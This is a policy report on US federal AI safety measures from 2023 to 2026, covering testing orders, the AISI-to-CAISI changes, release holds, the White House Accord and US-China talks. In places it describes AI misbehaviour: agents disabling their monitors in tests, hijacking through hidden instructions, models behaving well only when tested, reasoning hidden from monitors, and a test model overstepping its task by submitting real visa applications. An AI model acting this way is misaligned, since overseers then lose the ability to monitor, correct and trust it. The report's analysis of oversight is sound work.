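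Biden's testing orders largely covered models that companies would release to the public, while Trump's memorandum covers AI that the military and intelligence agencies use. The Commerce secretary was an addressee of NSM-25 but not of NSPM-11. The Secretary of War, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

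NSPM-11 has no counterpart to AISI's tests of unreleased models for biological, chemical or autonomous dangers. Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed three days earlier, only partly makes up for this. According to the Federal Register text, developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. CyberScoop reported that an earlier draft would have allowed 90 days. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark that measures only cyber capabilities.

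In one respect, Trump's memorandum deals with control more directly than Biden's did. It requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is controllable. The White House defines this as people being able to watch how a system runs and what results it produces, and to step in to correct it, which is close to the opposite of loss of control. Agencies must also prioritize research on controllability, again without funding. Some of the concern is with vendors rather than AI, though. Contracts must ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially change a system that troops depend on. A company with that power would be a problem for the military, but the system would still be under someone's control.

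Commentators disagreed about the direction of the change. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described it as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first, while Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) read the memorandum and the executive order together as a more cautious stance. Small Wars Journal's description fits the memorandum better, since the memorandum's stated policy is to accelerate the development and use of AI for national security. Klare's reading fits the executive order, in which an administration that had begun by leaving AI companies alone asked to see their models early.

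NSPM-11 does not mention TRAINS. The taskforce no longer has a presidential order behind it, but the Commerce Department could continue it under its own authority. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in mid-June the center was still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies, though White House officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments.

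### What the orders show about priorities

NSM-25 is good evidence that somebody in the Biden White House took the possibility of AI building dangerous AI seriously enough to list it alongside biological weapons. It is weak evidence of how much the White House cared, because no budget shrank to pay for the orders, no company faced a penalty, and the next president was left to meet the testing deadlines. TRAINS is somewhat better evidence, since agencies had to give up staff time for it, although NIST has not said how much.

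Officials may have accepted the memorandum's voluntary terms because they thought the danger was small, or because they thought it was large but doubted that a president could force companies to hand over unreleased models without a new law. Trump, however, evidently wanted testing to stay voluntary, because his executive order rules out reading its testing section as authority for mandatory licensing or government approval of new models.

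Secrecy makes performance harder to judge. Some of it is reasonable, because a published cyber benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect, as Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. But she objects that Trump's order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The administration finished the voluntary framework that sets the testing rules in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

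Under these conditions, outsiders can't tell whether an agency has run a hundred careful tests or none. The government might also be doing more about loss of control than the public orders show, since Biden's memorandum has a classified annex and Trump ordered one for his own memorandum.

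## The 2025 renaming and the center's work since

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick turned the testing center, AISI, into CAISI and gave it a list of six duties. The list did not mention autonomy, although Biden's memorandum, which was still in force, required the center to test models for harmful autonomous behavior. Both sets of instructions applied for the next year, at least on paper.

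### AISI's duties and CAISI's

In May 2024 the Commerce Department published a strategic vision for AISI, based on the ideas that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. AISI's goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread safe practices among developers, and help institutions in the US and abroad coordinate. Lutnick's list, in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), partly overlaps with those goals. The table compares the two. Its AISI column also includes the center's duties under Biden's memorandum.

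| Area of work | AISI | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with AI companies | Main government contact for testing frontier models | Kept, for testing and research on commercial AI |
| Testing models | Voluntary, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, harmful autonomy, and building other dangerous models | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks"; autonomy not mentioned |
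| Guidance | Safety practices for developers | Narrowed to security guidelines, plus help with voluntary industry standards |
| Work with other agencies | Joint work on testing with defense, energy and other agencies | Kept |
| Foreign models | No separate public duty | Added: the abilities, hidden flaws and political influence of rival states' AI, and the state of international competition |
| Work abroad | Coordination on AI safety | Replaced with opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and securing American dominance of standards |

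Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". AISI's tests were voluntary, though, so it had no power to limit innovators.

The duties concerning other countries were a more substantial change. Two of the six are mostly about rival states' AI, and a third is partly about resisting foreign regulation. Lutnick announced no money for this work, so the center had to take time from other work to do it. In 2024 the department had wanted the rules for AI to come from societies that "uphold human rights, safety, and trust", but the 2025 duties mention neither rights nor safety.

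### Room for loss of control in the new wording

The six duties don't mention loss of control either, so it could only have remained part of the center's work under a broader phrase. The most likely one is the instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks", because cyber, biological and chemical dangers are given only as examples.

Loss of control is only partly "demonstrable." An evaluator can put an agent in a simulated company network, give it a task, and watch whether it disables the software that monitors it. The result is as demonstrable as a model's answer to a question about nerve agents. But nobody can safely demonstrate that a more capable system would escape permanently, because a successful demonstration would itself be a disaster. The term therefore leaves room for tests of how present models behave, but probably not for work based mainly on forecasts.

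Lutnick also told the center to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone has planted in a system and can set off with a trigger. A Chinese model with a backdoor would still be under somebody's control, but methods for finding planted behavior might also expose a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test, one of the main worries about loss of control. Lutnick did not tell CAISI to look for covert behavior in American models, though it was free to do so.

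By March 2026, the center's own account of its work had moved further from the subject. In slides for an advisory committee, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas:

- spreading AI through the American economy
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

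Work on loss of control would fit best under secure deployment.

### The Action Plan's tasks

The White House added to the center's work in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a long list of policy recommendations. It recommended that CAISI should:

- evaluate frontier models for national security risks, together with their developers
- look for security weaknesses and foreign influence that rivals' AI could bring into American infrastructure
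- study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate
- publish guidelines to help federal agencies test their own AI, and hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year
- help write security standards for data centers that handle sensitive work
- help the teams that respond to computer emergencies prepare for incidents involving AI

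The plan also made the center a partner in a research program on interpretability and control. It provided no money for any of this.

The law firm Steptoe notes in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that CAISI can't issue regulations, although its evaluations might prompt agencies that can to do so. The first task resembles Biden's testing orders but sets no minimum number of models and no deadline. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the dangers that motivated it were new kinds of cyberattack and AI help with weapons of mass destruction, both forms of misuse.

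The last task turned out to matter most for loss of control, though its wording gave little sign of this. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, quotes the plan's reasoning that the government should be ready to limit the effects on critical services if AI systems fail. NIST and CAISI later used the task as a basis for guidance on agents that evade their operators' controls.

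### Company agreements and the 40 evaluations

The center kept its agreements with companies after it was renamed. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since the Biden administration, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST describes these as renegotiated versions of earlier partnerships. They cover tests before and after release and allow testing in classified settings. Any changes a company makes in response to the tests are voluntary.

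Developers often give the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This makes the tests more informative about misuse, because a model that refuses to write attack code might still be able to write it. It is less helpful for studying loss of control, because removing safeguards may also change how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. The test version is therefore an imperfect guide to the public version.

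NIST claimed in May 2026 that the center had completed "more than 40" evaluations, but it is unclear when the count began. The rate was nearly four a month if the count began with the renaming, or between one and two if it began in November 2023. The center paid for its 2026 work from its $10 million appropriation and, according to Transformer, a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. The loan was split over two years, so it would add about $5 million to what the center could spend in 2026.

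Transformer also reports that OpenAI's published account of its tests on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. This might mean that CAISI finds less, that it reports more of its findings in classified form, or that the companies had other reasons for leaving its findings out. The comparison covers only a few models, so it gives some reason to doubt the center's output but doesn't prove a poor record.

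The May announcement soon disappeared from the department's website. The Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times reported that White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished Trump's June executive order on AI security. The removal did not by itself cancel any agreement, and there is no report that any company withdrew.

### What the center published

The model assessments in NIST's list of AI news for 2026 cover Chinese systems. One is of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the center evaluated in April. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Z.ai released in June with open weights, so anyone can download and run it.

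The center found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Its cyber skills were about equal to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. The center compares models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance.

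GLM-5.2's safeguards let the model help agents develop tools for cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, but they seemed to resist agent hijacking better than those of other Chinese open-weight models. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. Hijacking is a form of misuse because control passes from the operator to the attacker. None of the center's key findings concerns whether GLM-5.2 would act against its operator without anyone instructing it to.

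The center's publications are a skewed sample of what it tested, so they don't establish that it mostly tested Chinese models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and publish test results, whereas American companies share unreleased models under agreements and have trade secrets to protect. The Action Plan also encouraged the center to publish on Chinese models.

The center's other output in 2026 included a report on the statistics of model evaluations, another on monitoring AI systems after release, joint work with the British institute, and an agreement to support testing when the government buys AI. Some of this would help anyone studying loss of control. For example, an operator needs good monitoring to catch an agent misbehaving. But the same work is useful for ordinary reliability, so it is weak evidence of the center's reasons for doing it.

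### The halt in publication

In June 2026 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to design a classified benchmark for frontier models. Some officials complained to the Wall Street Journal that CAISI was already doing this work and that Cairncross wanted more say over it. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the center's role.

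The halt was partial. The center finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, about a month after the reported instruction, and it published guidance in October. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it reported in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". But the October guidance was not a model assessment, and in August members of Congress were asking why the center's safety reports on AI systems had stopped.

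### Guidance on agents that evade their controls

The October guidance is the center's clearest work on loss of control after 2025. The center wrote it with the NSA and CISA for companies that train and test frontier models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it covers agents that, without instruction, undermine the rules and safeguards meant to limit a task or preserve human oversight. This is close to loss of control, except that the operator still has a chance to regain control.

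The guidance consists of ten practices, grouped under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. They are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Under the guidance, a company training an agent on coding problems should watch for unexpected activity, such as the agent sending messages to a server outside the test. If the company finds any, it should stop the activity, confirm that the agent is contained before letting it resume work, and notify the government.

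MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a workshop with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that AI agents may fail faster than people can react. NIST intends to update its main guide to computer security incidents and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

NIST's AI consortium changed in a similar way. When NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026, it set up six task groups covering testing, risks, measurement, bias, documentation, and chemical and biological security (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). None was specifically about controlling agents. NIST has since added Task Group 8, on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment, and its members commented on the October guidance. It is hard to tell whether the consortium did more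 before it was renamed, because NIST had not published records of its meetings or results.

NIST presented the October guidance as progress on the Action Plan's incident-response task, and work on that task had begun by the May workshop. The July attack on Hugging Face probably made the subject more urgent, but it can't have been the only reason for the guidance.

### Whether the 2025 change abandoned safety

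People disagreed about the renaming from the start. ARI called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the renaming as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competitiveness. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

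ARI was right about the testing. The center kept its company agreements and its work with other agencies, and it was still testing unreleased models a year later. It also kept some of its expertise. In July 2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on getting models to do what people intend. Keeping him in that job suggests that the government had not given up on AI safety.

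Carvao was right that the priorities changed. The center gained new duties concerning foreign models and foreign regulation, and officials increasingly cited competition with China to justify its existence. But the center's work changed most sharply in June 2026, a year after the renaming, when the White House restricted its publications. Trump also rescinded Biden's memorandum that month, ending the only explicit presidential order to test for autonomous behavior.

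By contrast, the change to CAISSI gave the center a new name but left its duties almost the same. NIST last updated *Super intelligence* (2017), its general page on the subject, on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to use the term. The center probably took its new name at about the same time.

Names and mission statements are poor evidence of what an agency's staff do each day. They show what its leaders want Congress, companies and job applicants to think the agency is for. They may affect the work indirectly, since a researcher who cares about loss of control might prefer to join a "safety institute". The center published its most relevant guidance on loss of control after "safety" had been dropped from its name and Biden's order on autonomy no longer applied. The government therefore did not fully abandon this work in June 2025, but the center now does it at its own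 discretion and could stop without breaking any public instruction.

### Directors and the move toward the White House

In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials removed him when they realized he had worked for the company, which was feuding with the administration. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him and resigned in July after three months. NIST director Arvind Raman then took over as acting director, and the center still had no permanent director in November.

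Transformer concluded in July that the administration had "sidelined" the center. The center seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted it, but the results apparently had little effect on that decision. No law requires companies or other agencies to act on the center's findings.

In October, according to CNA, a White House official told The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. The official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the center about six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns left. In November, the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that center officials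 had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center, so the exact arrangement is unclear.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

Both sides are partly right, but the center had less independence to lose than the critics suggest. It has no statute of its own, it belongs to a department run by a political appointee, and the White House had already removed one of its directors. It did have a place in an agency known for neutral measurement, and some freedom to publish. It lost that freedom partly because of Cairncross, one of its two new managers, and that loss is the critics' best evidence.

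One reason for hope is that Kratsios told Congress in July that the center could use more resources. Three officials close to the President could also correct the center's main weakness in June by making sure that decision-makers see test results before they restrict or release a model. But the officials' personal influence could grow while the center's public role shrinks. On 24 November, the newest model assessment in the news section of the center's NIST page was still the July assessment of GLM-5.2.

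## Reporting rules, release decisions and voluntary pledges

The testing center's work appears in the federal budget, but other caution measures have cost the Treasury little more than officials' time, so a comparison of budgets leaves them out. One of these measures nevertheless took a leading company's newest models off the market for 18 days. The table lists the main ones by date, and its last column gives the aim that best fits each measure's text or the reason officials gave for it.

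| Measure | In effect | What enforced it | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | From July 2023 | Company reputation | Misuse, plus one test related to loss of control |
| Reporting duty for very large models | Early 2024 to January 2025 | Criminal penalties | Misuse and theft, with some loss of control |
| Export restriction on Mythos and Fable | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Export control law | Misuse and foreign access, perhaps also a dispute with the company |
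| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Late June to 9 July 2026 | A request that was hard to refuse | Misuse and foreign access |
| White House Accord | From 29 September 2026 | Company reputation | Misuse and loss of control |
| Demand to disclose incidents | From 9 October 2026 | No announced penalty | Mostly agents acting without instruction |

### The 2023 promises and reporting duty

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September. Each company promised that before releasing a model more powerful than those already available, it would have people inside and outside the company test the model for dangers such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. The companies also promised to guard unreleased models against theft and to publish reports on what their models could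 and couldn't do.

Most of these commitments concerned misuse and public trust, but one of the listed tests was whether a model could copy itself, which it would need to do to survive its developer's attempts to delete it. A company that skipped the test would have faced no penalty beyond embarrassment, unless the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had argued that breaking a public promise deceived consumers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a copy of the Associated Press story, says companies agreed under Biden to share details with the new testing center. The center was created four months after the first commitments, so that agreement must have come later.

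Biden turned part of this into a legal duty in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President collect information from industry to assess whether it can meet the country's defense needs. Deliberately withholding such information is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Critics thought the order stretched a law about defense supplies by using it to ask for AI test results. No court ruled on the question while the order was in force.

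The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if its training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters, able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second in theory, had to report those too. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the higher model threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

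Real training runs are less efficient, and at 40 percent of the theoretical speed, reaching the threshold would take about 29 days. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Biden was therefore aiming at the next generation of models rather than those already on sale.

A company above the threshold had to tell the government about:

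- training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that training from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and how the company protected them
- the results of its red-team tests, and what it had done about them

Biden's executive order addressed loss of control in two places. Until NIST published guidance on testing, companies had to include in their reports any results on whether a model could replicate itself. The order's definition of models of concern also covered those that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. This was more explicit than anything in Biden's national security memorandum a year later. But the order required companies only to report the tests they chose to run, and it gave officials no power to stop a release.

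The Commerce Department began using this authority in early 2024 and in September proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a trade-law site. The White House later described Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful". The companies' reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they ever changed a decision. Ending the duty saved almost no money, so the change would not show up in a budget table for 2024 and 2025.

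### The export restriction on Mythos and Fable

For its first 16 months, the second Trump administration mostly let AI companies decide when to release models. It delayed even an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for early government access to models. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the White House pulled a draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. He signed a milder version on 2 June.

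The Commerce Department took a much stricter step ten days later, on Friday 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under export control law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, so the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as customers abroad. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality that evening, so it turned both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

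The mandatory licensing clause in the order Trump had just signed limited only that order. The Commerce Department used a separate power, which had the effect of requiring a license for two particular models.

Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, the company it restricted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details, but that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which someone got Fable to find a few minor software flaws that were already known. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in making the finding sound trivial, and the government published no evidence.

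On 26 June the department let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. It withdrew the restriction on both models four days later. In an announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-control term for the risk of a product reaching people who should not have it. He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported for Fortune. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what its developers intend, which would be relevant to loss of control, but Lutnick seems to have meant something closer to national security.

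The Standing (2026), an advocacy group's tracker, instead describes the directive as punishment. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over its limits on military use of its models, and had told agencies to stop doing business with the company. The tracker adds that comparable models faced no restriction. That point weakened within two weeks, when the government asked OpenAI to hold back a model too. But OpenAI's request followed weeks of discussion, while Anthropic received a letter on a Friday evening, so the dispute may have affected how harshly officials acted even if it wasn't why they acted.

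It is also unclear who made the decision. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department issued the directive, but the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to Trump, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to help restore access. The testing center's director was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic the following week.

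### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the next company affected. Gizmodo, citing The Information, reported that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Lutnick then called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to advise against even a limited launch before other agencies had approved it. OpenAI released the model in late June to around 20 government-approved organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Tom's Hardware reported that officials considered further customers case by case.

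OpenAI broadly released the model on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration had given a "green light", saying OpenAI didn't need one (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best products overnight and had good reason to treat the request as an order. Fear may not have been its only motive, since a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Altman told his staff that this was not the company's "preferred long term model" for releases.

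The stated worry was again cyber capability. Fortune (2026) describes the aim as keeping such abilities from "bad actors or hostile nation-states", which concerns misuse and foreign access. OpenAI's documentation included a result more relevant to loss of control. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, could control its written reasoning when told to in 1.3 percent of cases, up from 0.4 percent for its predecessor. Researchers track this rate because a model that can control its written reasoning may be able to hide its plans from a monitor. The rate was still low, and none of the reports suggests that it contributed to the hold.

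Transformer describes the testing center as peripheral to this decision too, so the center had little say in either of the year's two strongest federal actions on frontier models.

### Why a hold can matter more than a grant

If a company expected a new model to bring in $20 million a day, an 18-day hold would delay or eliminate $360 million of revenue. Within half a day, this amount would exceed the testing center's annual appropriation. The government would have spent only the time needed to write a letter and answer the phone.

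A hold applies directly to a developer's decision to release an agent, while a grant program funds research that developers can ignore. If Congress gave universities $100 million to study how to make agents easier to shut down, the researchers might find good methods, but a developer could still release its next agent without using them.

A release hold matters more when a developer's lead is short. The testing center estimated that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind OpenAI. If a developer's lead lasts around 180 days, an 18-day hold uses up a tenth of it. Companies may also change their plans to avoid the next hold, which would make the total effect larger than the 18-day delay.

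But a hold is a poor substitute for research on loss of control, because it gives people time but no guidance on how to use it. It also mostly affects customers, whereas the July attack on Hugging Face came from agents inside an OpenAI test. Holding GPT-5.6 back from the public for another year wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from running agents internally. The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees did apply inside a developer, but it was based on nationality, which has nothing to do with whether a model is under control.

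Neither hold followed published criteria. The voluntary framework might have provided some, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework.

### The White House Accord

By September, companies had disclosed a series of cases in which their models reached external systems during tests. Trump responded with another set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

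The companies accepted four layers of checks. A company training a coding agent, for example, would run software to detect signs that the agent is reaching systems it shouldn't. An internal team would check that this monitoring works and that people fix the problems it detects. An outside auditor would independently assess the same controls, and a committee of the board would receive the reports.

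The Accord's wording comes closer to describing loss of control than the reasons given for either hold did. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, companies will monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment, and ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects that phrase to the companies' disclosures, including four cases at Anthropic. The Accord also covers cyber, biological and chemical misuse.

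Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties, supervising agency, certification or technical standard for the auditors to apply. None of the four layers involves reporting to the government or the public. The text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. ABC News reported that, as of 8 November, the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

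InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signatories, welcomed the Accord on 30 November but argued that promises are not enough. He warned that a single company breaking its pledges could endanger the public. He asked Congress for mandatory testing and for a power to block both training and release when a model's safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve later ones, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

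Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That is more than twice as long as the government's restriction on Mythos and Fable, so voluntary restraint can be substantial. However, the delay is hard to credit to the Accord, since nothing in the four layers provides for one. Other companies are also not required to delay their own training.

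### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. It reports to Trump and Wiles, and its members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump gave it the jobs of keeping America ahead in AI and protecting Americans' interests, two aims that could conflict.

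The group has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. If counted from the group's creation, that period ends on 1 February 2027. According to TechRadar, the group's subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and breach reporting, and Trump could extend its work. On 4 December the group was about halfway through the 120 days, so little can be concluded from its lack of final recommendations.

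It did act on one case almost at once. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one online and used it. The department processed none of the applications. The episode falls well short of loss of control, but nobody had told the model to submit real applications.

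The Force responded that developers must immediately disclose such incidents and repair any harm. A few days later it put Michael in charge of designing a reporting process. On 17 October, Clayton used the visa case to explain why the group was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an automated news summary, therefore overstates the October demand by calling it a binding mandate, though it acknowledges that nobody has specified the penalties. The incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published that month are also voluntary.

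If reporting becomes mandatory, its design will matter. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's news item, claims that the Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. This is thin sourcing for an important policy. Limiting liability would make companies less likely to hide accidents when they happen, but it would also give companies less reason to prevent accidents.

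The Justice Department has set up a related task force with a narrower purpose. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its founding memorandum of 13 October, which concerns misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations and people or companies breaking the law. The department's usual tools suit such cases because prosecutors look for a person who meant to do wrong. When there is no such person, Clayton would hold the developer responsible: "If your product does that, you are responsible." No statute yet applies that rule to AI agents in general.

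## The US–China talks on AI risk

The Biden administration held one session on AI risk with Chinese officials, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump took up the subject again in 2026 in meetings with Chinese President Xi Jinping. That September the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but in late November it was still unclear how the channel would work. The talks have cost the Treasury almost nothing, and the same is true of the pledges AI companies have made at home.

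### One day in Geneva

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts held the first dialogue on 14 May 2024.

Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), they brought officials from the Commerce Department, which houses the testing center. China sent officials from its foreign affairs, science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission and internet regulator, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither list includes a defense ministry, so the session was poorly suited to settling questions about military AI.

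The Americans described their approach to managing AI risk, said AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on AI, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. The United States had been limiting China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. The two sides' complaints had little to do with AI systems escaping human control. Both governments called the talks constructive, but published separate summaries and announced no joint commitments.

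China announced in August 2024 that the two sides would hold a second round of talks at a suitable time, but none had taken place when Biden left office the following January. Neither government gave a clear public reason. The change of administration probably explains why there was no second round in 2025, since Trump dropped much of Biden's AI policy and was in a trade dispute with China for much of the year. It can't explain the eight months after Geneva, when Biden was still president. An American election was approaching then, and officials may have doubted that another day of trading complaints was worthwhile, but this is a guess from the timing.

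### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this affirmation in their accounts of the meeting. It came from a leaders' meeting on many subjects, though people sometimes treat it as a result of the Geneva dialogue, or even as its second round.

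The statement is about military use. China could honor it even if a Chinese company lost control of an AI agent that trades shares. It would also permit a general to launch missiles on the advice of a faulty AI system, because a human would still have made the decision. It does reduce one very dangerous loss-of-control risk, since an AI system without authority to launch nuclear weapons can't launch them by mistake.

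The statement added little to existing US policy, because a 2022 review of US nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons. China had not made that promise publicly before, so the statement was more informative about China. Neither country offered the other a way to check that it was keeping the promise.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases among the results, but doesn't mention AI. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that the two governments would start a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026).

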